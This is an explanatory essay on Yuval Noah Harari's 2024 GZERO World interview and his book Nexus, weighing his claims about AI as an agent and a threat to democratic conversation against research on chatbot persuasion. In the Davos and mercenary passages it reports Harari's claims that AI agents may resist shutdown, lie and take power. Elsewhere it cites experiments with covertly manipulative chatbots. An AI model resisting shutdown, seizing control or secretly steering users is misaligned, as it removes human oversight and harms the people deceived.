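# Yuval Noah Harari on GZERO World with Ian Bremmer (2024): the interview and the AI argument of Nexus

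## The interview and its relation to Nexus

In March 2024 the political scientist Ian Bremmer interviewed the historian Yuval Noah Harari before an audience in New York for *GZERO World*, a weekly programme on US public television with a companion podcast. They talked mostly about a children's book and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, but also about artificial intelligence, which Harari described as the first technology that can take power away from people. That September he published *Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI*, which makes the same case at greater length and includes much of the underlying theory, which he did not present in the interview.

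Harari, an Israeli born in 1976, holds an Oxford doctorate and teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He is best known for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species published in English in 2014. By January 2024 his books had sold more than 45 million copies, according to Bertelsmann's *‘Nexus’: PRH Announces New Work By Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). He told Bremmer that he hardly thought about AI when he wrote *Sapiens*, and that his interest began around 2016 with *Homo Deus*. At the time of the interview, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, was taking him on as a research fellow. CSER's *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order* (2024) reports that he gave a talk there mainly about avoiding a world war, which he thinks humanity must do before it can deal with its other existential risks.

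Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and later GZERO Media, which produces the programme. "GZERO" is his term for a world without a leader, in which the United States no longer wants to act as global policeman and nobody else will. On GZERO World he interviews politicians and writers about that world. GZERO Media's *10 memorable quotes on GZERO World with Ian Bremmer in 2024* (2024) records that his guests that year included the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Harari pitched his remarks about AI to the programme's foreign-affairs audience.

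### The taping, the broadcast and the podcast

The conversation took place on 3 March 2024 at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. It exists in two main versions. The broadcast, PBS's *Why the World isn't Fair* (2024), first aired on 8 March and runs for just under 27 minutes, including Bremmer's introduction and a closing puppet satire. The podcast, GZERO World's *Why the world isn't fair* (2024), came out on 9 March and is listed at 71 minutes. Its transcript, GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, is a much fuller record than the broadcast. On 12 March, GZERO Media also released the AI passage as a separate clip, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), with Harari's phrase "social weapon of mass destruction" in the headline.

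The book under discussion was *Unstoppable Us, Vol. 2: Why the World Isn't Fair*, the second in Harari's series of histories for children. It is about the origins of injustice and inequality. 92NY's *Yuval Noah Harari in Conversation with Ian Bremmer* (2024) advertised the evening as a discussion of those subjects, with Israel's war against Hamas and the coming US election as the background. The advertisement mentions "21st century technology" in passing but does not mention AI.

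Penguin Random House had announced *Nexus* on 22 January, six weeks before the taping. *Yuval Noah Harari & Ian Bremmer at The 92nd Street Y* (Harari, 2024), the notice that accompanied the video on Harari's YouTube channel, listed the book as forthcoming. But in either transcript, neither man names it or uses the phrase "alien intelligence", which is Harari's term for AI in *Nexus* and elsewhere. On stage he spoke of "a non-human intelligence". In the podcast he used the word "alien" to describe life since the invention of farming, which he thinks human bodies have never got used to.

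### Stories, and a rock in Jerusalem

Bremmer began with the main idea of the children's book, that unfairness in human societies comes largely from stories. Harari uses the word for any shared belief, such as a religion or a nation, that lets large numbers of strangers cooperate. He reasons that fifty hunter-gatherers all know each other and can settle a disagreement by sitting down together. In a kingdom of a million people, each person knows at most a tiny fraction of the others, yet they all have to follow the same rules. A shared story makes this possible. In his example, national feeling leads people to pay taxes honestly so that strangers can have healthcare.

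Harari used Jerusalem, where he works, to show how the same beliefs can set people against each other. He told the audience that it is "a very ordinary place", with stones, trees, cats and pigeons. It has olives but no oil fields or gold mines. People have fought over it for thousands of years because they believe a particular stone is holy. He quoted Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on "the rock of our existence", and answered that it is just a rock, and that millions of people are willing to kill and die for it because of what they believe about it.

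In the podcast, Harari takes the example further by citing the Palestinian philosopher Sari Nusseibeh, who warned that Jews and Muslims with nuclear weapons were about to commit one of history's worst massacres over a rock. He also jokes about his husband, who had just bought Apple's new augmented-reality headset, saying that people invented that technology thousands of years ago and called it the Holy Book. Its readers, he says, walk around Jerusalem and see angels and prophets on top of the ordinary streets.

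From this he concluded that humans do not fight over territory and food, as wolves and chimpanzees do, but over "imaginary stories in their minds". That is too strong, and he gives some of the evidence against it himself when he says later in the podcast that farming gave war "a huge boost" because there was now "much more to fight over". Farming added fields and full granaries, which are territory and food. His point about shortages also has a gap. Even if there is enough land between the Mediterranean and the Jordan for everybody's houses, schools and hospitals, two peoples can still want the same hill, the same wells, or a border that they could defend.

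A weaker claim survives both objections. Whatever starts a conflict, a million strangers need some shared belief to take the same side, and shared beliefs can make a thing impossible to divide. Jerusalem is a good example, since the rock has little value apart from what people believe about it. Harari's argument about AI requires only this weaker claim. If large societies depend on stories to hold together, whoever writes the stories has power over the society, and he thinks machines may soon write them.

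Harari thinks people have some power over their stories. He compares stories to knives, which can be used to murder somebody, save a life in surgery or cut salad. His hopeful example is feminism, which quickly overturned a belief about men and women that had looked natural for thousands of years, with very little violence by the revolutionaries. In the podcast he also describes three modern views of history. Fascists see an inevitable struggle between nations or races, and Marxists see one between classes. In both views, only force can settle anything. Liberals hold that people everywhere share certain experiences, so at least some injustices can be remedied by talking and changing what people believe. Harari plainly prefers the liberal view, which gives him a particular reason to worry about anything that might stop people from talking to each other. That worry is a large part of his complaint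 against AI.

### The place of AI in the conversation

The children's book and the subjects that branch off from it (early farming, epidemics, dogs, military budgets, climate change, the treatment of animals) take up about half of the podcast. AI comes next and accounts for roughly a seventh of the transcript. The later topics are the war in Ukraine and the state of conservative parties, then Israel and Gaza with questions from the audience, and finally Harari's mental habits: two hours of meditation a day, no smartphone except in emergencies, and a month each year off the grid.

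Harari turned the conversation to AI. Bremmer had mentioned it in passing as a problem without borders, but his question was whether Harari would have been more useful to the world if he had lived a little earlier or later. Harari replied that the time for his kind of story was now, because "we are at the edge of the cliff" and control over both power and stories was about to pass to AI.

A viewer of the broadcast would not know this. The producers joined the cliff speech to an earlier answer about what parents should tell their children in dangerous times, so the two sound like a single answer. To fit the interview into around twenty minutes, they cut most of the material on farming, all of the discussion of feminism and animals, and the exchange about conservatives. They cut less of the material on AI, so its share of the conversation rose to about 30 per cent. People who know the interview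 only from television could easily think it was mainly about AI and war.

The four main AI passages are in both versions. In them Harari argues that AI takes power from humans, that a non-human intelligence may soon write the world's dominant stories, that bots (programs that converse online and may pass for people) could ruin public conversation, and that dictators have reason to fear AI too. The producers mostly cut the supporting material:

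- a comparison of ChatGPT to an amoeba, with the AI equivalent of a Tyrannosaurus perhaps ten years away;
- the example of the board game Go, in which computer programs found ways to play that no human had thought of in 3,000 years;
- the claim that democracy and finance are two of the weakest links in the next few years;
- the history of democracy, which Harari says could not exist on a large scale before the 18th century because the information technology for it did not exist;
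- the remark that no single nation can regulate AI.

Some of these cuts damage the argument. In the podcast, Harari says that "democracy is a conversation" and then explains how AI might break that conversation. The broadcast omits this premise, so when he warns that "the conversation could simply collapse", viewers haven't been told which conversation he means or why a political system should depend on it. A few sentences later he suggests that with the new technology, "again, democracy becomes impossible". The "again" refers to a passage about the centuries before large democracies existed, which the producers also cut.

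The broadcast also leaves out the amoeba and Go, so it contains very little to explain why he expects so much change within ten years. It drops finance from the AI discussion altogether, as well as the "I'm not sure, but" that introduced the two weakest steps in his argument. The remark about regulation was about the closest he came in the interview to proposing a policy on AI. The producers did keep his most important qualification. When Bremmer asked whether the takeover of stories was inevitable, Harari said that as a historian he tends not to believe in inevitability, and that in 2024 humans still controlled the direction in which AI was developing. The podcast is still the fairer basis for judging the argument, because the broadcast keeps his alarm but leaves out some of his reasons for it.

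### Nexus

In *Nexus*, published on 10 September 2024, Harari asks why a species that knows so much uses its power so badly. "Our problem, then, is a network problem," he answers. People gain power by cooperating in large networks held together by information, much of it fiction, so a network can grow stronger without growing wiser. The book has eleven chapters in three parts, and the 2025 paperback adds an afterword. The first part is a history of human networks, from myths and written records to modern democracies and totalitarian states. The second is about what changes when computers join the network, with examples mostly from the 2010s, including the role of social media algorithms in ethnic violence in Myanmar. In the third, Harari asks how democracies, dictatorships and the international order might cope. City Lights' *Nexus* (2024) notes that the book was a number one *New York Times*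 bestseller. Reviewers disagreed sharply about it. *The Economist* thought that Harari had caught the spirit of the time "perfectly", a line that heads the praise on Penguin Random House's *Nexus* page. *Review of “Nexus”* (Konch, 2025), in the journal *AI & Society*, called the book a sweeping analysis. The reviewer for The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, ranked it among the worst of the many books on whether AI threatens humanity, and complained of "wild assumptions, truisms and hot reckons".

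Harari uses stories as an explanation in both the interview and *Nexus*, but the book gives bureaucracy equal weight. He writes that the stories of the Bible were essential to the Christian Church, but that there would have been no Bible without church officials to select, edit and distribute them. The book also describes how networks find and repair their own errors through institutions such as independent courts and scientific journals. The interview has no equivalent account, although on stage he did defend elections and civil servants against populist attack. *Nexus* also argues at length against what Harari calls the naive view of information, the belief that more information leads to truth and truth to wisdom. In the interview, this argument appears only as a question for technology executives: how could they build the most sophisticated information technology in history and leave people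 unable to talk with each other?

On AI itself, the interview and the book are much closer, sometimes nearly word for word. "How do you terrorize an AI?" Harari asked in New York, imagining himself as Stalin, and in the prologue to *Nexus* he asks how a human dictator could do it. He told Bremmer's audience that an atom bomb cannot decide whom to bomb; in the prologue he writes that "knives and bombs do not themselves decide whom to kill". He then adds that "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent", a line he did not use on stage.

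## AI as an agent and an "alien intelligence"

### The argument on stage

Harari argues that AI is an agent because, unlike earlier tools, it can decide for itself how to act. In the GZERO Media transcript, he tells Bremmer that every earlier tool, from stone knives to atom bombs, made humans more powerful because only a human could decide how to use it. An autonomous weapon can pick its own target, and a social media algorithm picks the news that a person sees. He concludes that humans as a species are already losing power quickly.

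He then makes the same argument about stories. He thinks AI differs from the printing press, to which people sometimes compare it, because a press can copy what he writes but "cannot write a single line by itself", and AI can. *Artificial Intelligence*, his short essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, let alone a new holy book. So he expects control of both stories and power to pass to AI unless people act.

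Both halves of the argument skip a step that depends on people. A machine may be able to choose targets and write scripture, but an army still has to let it choose them and somebody still has to believe what it writes. Harari partly allows for this by making his forecast conditional. He said that if people do nothing, then in "I don't know, 10 years" the stories that dominate the world will be the work of a non-human intelligence. He did not say how likely he thought people were to do nothing.

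To explain why ten years might be enough, he compared ChatGPT to an amoeba. Life took billions of years to get from the first microorganisms to *Tyrannosaurus rex*, but he said digital evolution is "millions of times faster", so AI might get there in ten. The arithmetic is loose, since a process a few million times faster would still need about a thousand years, and ten years requires a factor of several hundred million. His estimate has also varied. *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat that could wipe us out* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told London's CogX festival in September 2023 that the change could take 10 or 20 years. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 *Noema* interview about *Nexus*, he said 20 years and predicted AI's equivalent of the dinosaurs in 2040 or 2050.

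Harari's comparison of AI's development to the evolution of microorganisms into dinosaurs is vivid, but it doesn't support a predicted date. It is also an odd choice for him, since he denies that the outcome is inevitable. Nobody directed that evolution, but companies decide which AI systems to build, and governments can stop them.

### What counts as deciding

At CogX, Harari called AI a tool, "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" in Taylor's report. By the time of *Nexus* he insisted that it was not a tool, so a lot now depends on how he distinguishes an agent from a tool. He offered a test in a conversation with the podcaster Rich Roll, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said a coffee machine is really an AI if it invents a drink no human ever thought of and makes you a cup without asking. An agent in this sense makes decisions and has new ideas, so people cannot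 predict how it will develop. He told *Noema* that if you can anticipate everything a system will do, it is not AI.

Landmines complicate Harari's claim that earlier tools were not agents. The soldier who lays a mine chooses the field but not the victim, and the mine may kill somebody decades later, after the soldier is dead. If an agent is anything that determines who gets hurt without a person choosing, agents existed long before computers. Harari can use the coffee-machine test to exclude mines, since a mine follows one fixed rule and invents nothing. But the same test would exclude some autonomous weapons, such as a missile that, like a mine, follows a fixed rule and attacks whatever matches a stored radar signal.

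Harari's favourite example is the social media feed, which passes the test more easily. He says companies set their algorithms to increase engagement, the time people spend on a platform, and the algorithms found that hatred, fear and greed did this best, though nobody at Facebook or YouTube had asked for outrage. The software did find a method its owners had not foreseen, but the owners chose the target, made money from it and could have changed it when they saw the results. Much of the power in this case moved from one group of humans to another, from newspaper editors to a few technology companies.

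A software agent with a broad goal best fits Harari's description. Suppose a shopkeeper gives one access to the accounts and tells it to make the shop profitable. It might change suppliers, raise prices, answer complaints and drop half the stock, and the shopkeeper would hear about each decision afterwards or not at all. The shopkeeper chose the goal and can still revoke the agent's access, but has given up all the decisions in between, which make up most of the work of running a shop.

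Harari worries about these middle-level choices more than about robots. He expects "AI bureaucrats" in banks, companies, universities and armies to decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. He compares them to a brilliant corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless in the savannah but, within the American legal system, is more powerful than any lion. He puts little faith in an off switch for these AIs because, although a company can shut down one faulty program, nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armies at once.

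In the same interview, Harari discussed the Israeli military's use of AI to find targets during the war in Gaza, where humans did the shooting. Some people told him that officers bombed whatever the system picked, with very little checking. Others said that analysts first reviewed the evidence on every building. Harari did not know which account to believe and suspected that practice changed over the course of the war. If the first account is right, the software was in effect choosing whom to kill, although no weapon was autonomous, whereas under the second it only helped analysts do their research very quickly. The program could be the same in both accounts. Whether an AI is an agent therefore depends partly on how much people check its output, which the claim "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent" leaves out.

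### What "alien" means

In the *Noema* interview, Harari says he thinks of AI as an acronym for "alien intelligence". He means that AI is not organic and that it handles information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans, not that it comes from outer space.

Harari thinks the word "artificial", which describes AI's origin, is becoming less accurate. CleanTechnica's *How "Move 37" Revealed The Perils Of AI*, an account of an extract from *Nexus* that *The Guardian* published in August 2024, explains that he sees AI becoming less artificial and more alien as it develops, because it depends less on human designs. For the same reason, he considers "human-level intelligence" a misleading yardstick, since it suggests that AI is becoming more like the human mind, while he thinks it is developing in a different direction.

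Harari does not use "alien" to mean conscious. He told Bremmer that AI has no feelings of its own yet, and he took the same position at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", even if an AI can describe love better than any poet (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). In the same speech, he said that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". The two statements are compatible only if "will" refers to behaviour, such as resisting a shutdown, and he did not explain that.

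An alien intelligence does not have to be hostile. Harari asked the CogX audience to imagine an alien species arriving in five years. Maybe they will be nice and cure cancer, he said, but they will take control of the world, and people would be terrified. His argument is about who is in charge, whether or not the aliens are kind. He credits films like *The Terminator* with drawing attention to AI early, but thinks they have made people complacent, because viewers see no robot rebellion and assume everything is fine.

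### Move 37 and language models

Harari's main evidence that AI thinks differently is the Go example that the producers cut from the broadcast. He was referring to AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, both from the AI company DeepMind. *Nexus* recounts AlphaGo's 2016 match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked so strange that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal, and AlphaGo won. CleanTechnica reports that Harari concludes from this that AI can find ideas that millions of human players missed, and that the people who built it may be unable to explain how. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that AlphaGo was a black box even to its makers.

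Go is unusually well suited to this kind of discovery. The rules are complete, somebody always wins, and a computer can easily play itself millions of times. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games, while AlphaZero started with only the rules. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. When the book club of the blog I'd Rather Be Writing discussed *Nexus*, its members debated whether AI is alien at all or just reflects human data in bulk. Harari told Bremmer that something like move 37 was likely to happen next in politics and religion. Unlike Go, these fields have no final score, and a computer can't quickly test millions of political systems against each other.

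A model that learns from human text is not necessarily confined to human ideas, at least where somebody can check its answers. Mathematical proofs can be checked, for example, so a language model can try many arguments and keep the valid ones, much as AlphaGo learned to prefer moves that led to wins.

Move 37 was both original and baffling, but the two do not have to go together. If a model found a short proof that experts had missed, that would support Harari's first lesson but only part of his second, because the experts could read the proof line by line even if nobody could say how the model found it. In culture, the closest thing to a score is the size of the audience, so if AI does to stories what AlphaGo did to Go, it will probably happen in feeds that measure every click, where software can try thousands of versions and keep whatever holds people's attention.

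### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They call it a tool that people can and should keep under control, and deny that it is an agent in determining its own future. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread slowly, over decades, and that institutions will shape what it does. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

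Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), addresses a step missing from Harari's argument. It argues that a long chain of causes lies between what an AI can do and its effects on society. Harm and benefit come when somebody deploys a system, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most limits on AI's power lie outside the software and that an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They even think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intended. Harari agrees with some of this. At CogX he urged developers to separate development from deployment, because building something does not oblige anyone to release it.

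The most forceful reply came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Institutions cannot slow down a technology that people use without their approval. A hospital may take years to approve a program that predicts sepsis, while its doctors open ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

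The two sides also disagree about what AlphaZero shows. In a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but took two decades instead of AlphaZero's few hours because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to how much data the software needed, and says future systems may need less.

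The reply weakens the prediction of slow adoption more than the claim about control. A doctor who asks ChatGPT whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems still makes the decision. The 76 per cent figure measures how many doctors consult AI, and is little evidence of how many would overrule it. But chances to intervene help only if people take them, and a busy doctor, like a busy officer in Gaza, may stop checking the AI's advice long before anyone announces a change of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Harari treats a capability as if it were an outcome, but they are too confident that people will keep using the controls they have.

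### The forecast so far

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep improving but disagree with Harari about the consequences, so more capable models cannot settle this argument. Harari's forecast is about which stories will dominate the world, so the evidence has to come from what people read, watch and listen to.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that, as of September 2025, the manipulation of elections with AI that many people had thought imminent had not materialised. But they add that most observers had not expected AI companions to become so common, or foreseen some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users, such as the delusions often called "AI psychosis". These are effects on individuals, whereas Harari's forecast is about the beliefs that whole societies share.

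At Davos Harari still put the takeover in the future. In the Digital Watch transcript, he says that most of the words in people's minds will "soon" originate in a machine, and he asks his audience to imagine AIs founding a new religion. He also asks what the world will look like in ten years, with AIs "in command of language". When he spoke in New York, his ten-year period ended in about 2034, and by January 2026 it ended in 2036. The forecast is hard to test if its end date keeps moving, though two years would have been too early to expect a result anyway.

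### Taking power and handing it over

Harari held to his position at Davos, where he spoke on 20 January 2026, according to The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026). In New York he had compared stories to a knife that people can use for surgery, salad or murder. At Davos he called AI a knife that chooses by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He said AI could also lie and invent new kinds of knives.

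His new argument was that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people, so it will take over whatever consists of words, including law, books and religions with a holy text. The argument depends mostly on that premise about thinking. A court ruling consists of words, but it binds people because a judge with legal authority issued it and officials will enforce it, so even an AI that wrote better rulings than any judge would need someone to give it that authority.

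He came close to saying so himself when he asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and sue in court. The law already treats companies this way, as well as some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Human executives or trustees make the decisions for all of these, but an AI could make its own. He also asked whether other countries would let in AI-run American corporations if the United States granted AIs this status. An AI can become a legal person only if a legislature or a court makes it one.

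The session's moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, suggested that people would go on valuing human authors as they value Olympic runners, even though machines are faster. Harari asked whether she would also choose a human financial adviser over an AI that gave better advice. He then tells a story about medieval Britain in the World Economic Forum's video, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), which he half presents as myth. A British king hires Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. They win, notice that the country is rich and its people weak, and take it over. Harari says leaders understand this risk with human soldiers but hardly consider it when they bring in AI to fight their wars.

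In the story, the king first gives some power away and the mercenaries later take the rest. When Harari says that AI "can take power away from us", he doesn't distinguish between the two, though they call for different defences. People need monitoring and ways to shut AI down in case a system seizes control, while preventing a gradual surrender by its users requires laws and some agreement about which decisions to keep. Nearly all of his examples so far, from feeds to loan decisions, involve people handing over power. Even *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI.

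A gradual surrender of power is hard to notice as it happens, especially when the power goes to the AI bureaucrats Harari describes. A program that approves one loan is only completing a task. But if every bank in a country relies on such programs and stops checking them, the programs decide who can buy a house or start a business, without any parliament having voted on it.

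## Democracy as a conversation that AI can enter

Harari told Bremmer that democracy was one of the weakest links as AI spreads over the next few years, and his reasoning starts with history long before computers. A bot can join a political argument without anyone's permission, whereas a program can refuse someone a loan only if a bank gives it the authority.

### Why large democracies came late

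In GZERO Media's full transcript, Harari says that democracy requires people to debate the rules they live by. Ancient Athens was small enough to do this, but no whole country had the technical means until about the 18th century, and he finds no large-scale democracy before then. He concludes that democracy is "built on top of information technology" and that every change in the technology "necessarily shakes" it.

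The Roman Republic mostly supports Harari, though it can look like a counterexample because it ruled millions of people and held elections. Citizens had to come to Rome to vote, so most of those who lived far away had little say. "Necessarily" is harder to defend. Europe had printing presses for about three centuries before it had a large democracy, so the technology cannot be enough by itself, and democracies adopted the telephone without any obvious crisis. Harari says democracy also requires a national community strong enough to stop each tribe from fighting only for its own interests, so a democracy in his sense needs a shared story as well as a working conversation.

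### From attention to intimacy

Harari says AI "has hacked our conversations" because it has mastered language. For ten years, social media companies fought over people's attention. He thinks the contest is now moving to intimacy, which he calls the key to changing anyone's mind. He also thinks AI can fake a close relationship.

Harari asked the audience to imagine meeting somebody online and arguing about climate change or the US elections. The other party is a bot. Nothing will change its opinion, so the human is wasting time, while the bot learns more about the human with every reply and sharpens its arguments. It never gets angry or bored, and there could be hundreds of millions like it. He called this a "social weapon of mass destruction", one that could destroy trust between people and their ability to have a conversation.

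This argument mixes two different harms. Bots might persuade people, or they might make people so suspicious that they stop listening to strangers at all. Most of the experimental evidence is about persuasion.

### What information does

*Nexus* explains why Harari does not expect the truth to win such a contest. In the prologue, he calls information "the glue that holds networks together". Shared stories connect the 1.4 billion members of the Catholic Church, and a story can do this whether or not it is true.

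One of his examples is Cher Ami, a carrier pigeon famous for saving an American battalion from friendly artillery fire in the First World War. In 2021 the historian Frank Blazich found that headquarters had learned the battalion's position about twenty minutes before the pigeon arrived, and that there is no proof the pigeon was Cher Ami. By then, veterans and patriots had been visiting the stuffed bird at the Smithsonian for decades, and survivors of the battalion had come to accept the popular version of the story.

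Harari applied the same idea to printing when Walter Isaacson interviewed him in September 2024 for the PBS programme *Amanpour and Company*. Almost 200 years passed between the arrival of print in Europe and the flourishing of the scientific revolution. In that time, he said, hardly anyone bought Copernicus's book, while witch-hunting manuals were bestsellers. Print made all information cheaper, including nonsense. Europeans needed newspapers, scientific associations and journals to separate reliable information from nonsense, and such institutions are slow and expensive to build.

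*Nexus* calls institutions of this kind self-correcting mechanisms because they find and repair a network's errors. Voters can remove a bad government, a court can overrule an official, and a newspaper can expose both. All of them depend on people listening to objections. If the conversation fails, a democracy loses its means of noticing and fixing the failure, so Harari's worry about bots is more serious than a worry about rude or stupid debate.

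The theory somewhat underrates truth, because accurate information connects people too. Captains from different countries can use the same tide table because it is right. But Harari needs only the modest claim that more information does not reliably bring more truth, and research on chatbots gives that claim some support.

### Telling a bot from a person

Harari told Bremmer that people can no longer tell whether a stranger they meet online is a human or an AI. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, judges picked it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. When it had no character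 to play, they picked it 36 per cent of the time.

An experiment on 1,500 British adults seems to contradict this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had participants talk to a chatbot about a policy. Even in the group that saw no label, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. But this chatbot wrote polished replies full of facts, and nobody had told it to act like a person. Harari is right if a bot's operator sets out to deceive people, but otherwise people usually notice that they are talking to an AI.

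### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for AI's persuasive power. Just over 4,000 people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

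The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with a non-political chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. In a separate experiment, professional canvassers and an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence per person more than the control chat, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

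The AI won mainly by writing more. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants also found the slower AI more human-like. The long, instant, fact-heavy replies that make AI so persuasive also reveal that it is an AI, so Harari's undetectable bot would have to avoid them and would lose its advantage over the best humans. But it would still argue about as well as a coached debating champion, and its owner could run a million copies.

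Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Similarly, in an earlier study by many of the same researchers, with nearly 77,000 British participants, the chatbots' most persuasive arguments were dense with facts and evidence, but LSE reports that they tended to become less accurate as they became denser. Harari makes a similar point about print.

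### Is intimacy the key?

These results don't support Harari's claim about intimacy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this more directly, using conversations in which AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. The reduction in belief was much smaller when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. When they let it supply facts but did not ask it to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points.

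Knowing the listener also seems to add little. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that tailoring a message to a person, or letting that person talk with the AI, was much more persuasive than a single generic message. The result on tailoring fits well with other studies, but the result on interaction is in tension with them because they favour conversation.

These were all short encounters between strangers, but Harari was talking about a relationship that grows. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive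 conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot gains power over people's politics simply by spending time with them, but it is weaker evidence about intimacy. A person can use a chatbot for eight weeks to draft emails without growing fond of it. Those who seldom brought up economic policy would also have heard few of the covert arguments, so the small effect may reflect rare exposure as much as weak persuasion. Velez and his co-authors consider such rare exposure realistic because chatbots cannot force anyone into a political debate, and they conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. A proper test of Harari's claim would require people who had come to treat a chatbot as a friend and who talked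 politics with it.

Covert influence can work well on other kinds of decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The advisers that were secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, and most people still called them helpful. These participants had asked for advice and probably had no strong loyalty to any fitness tracker. Political views are harder to change, but many decisions that matter politically, such as whether to vote or which source to read, may be more like choosing a tracker.

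### The case that the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign cannot count on voters sitting through the conversation. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, which is an advantage but hardly a catastrophic one.

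Election experiments also found fairly small effects. Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points towards Donald Trump after talking to a chatbot that favoured him, and Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points the other way, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The effects were weaker a month later and seldom large enough to change a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues found an even steeper decline, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when they contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, yet there is no evidence that they have changed minds on a large scale outside experiments.

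There are good replies to some of this. A shift of two points can decide a close election, and undecided voters may move further than committed ones. A chatbot that people already consult every day can also get their attention more easily than a campaign that has to interrupt them. The supply of persuasive systems is hard to restrict, too. The University of Oxford (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can be trained to persuade as well as the largest ones.

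We also can't rely on the truth having a natural advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with almost 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI substantially raised belief when it argued for the theories and lowered it when it argued against them. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theories, so a lot depends on who writes the instructions. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief.

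The sceptics have the stronger argument about persuasion so far, but their evidence does much less to answer Harari's fear about trust. People might stop arguing with strangers online because any of them could be a bot, even if no bot had ever changed anyone's mind. Some evidence about AI that people recognise is encouraging. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought the message came from an AI. But Harari is worried about what happens when people cannot tell whether they are dealing with an AI, and these experiments did not create that doubt.

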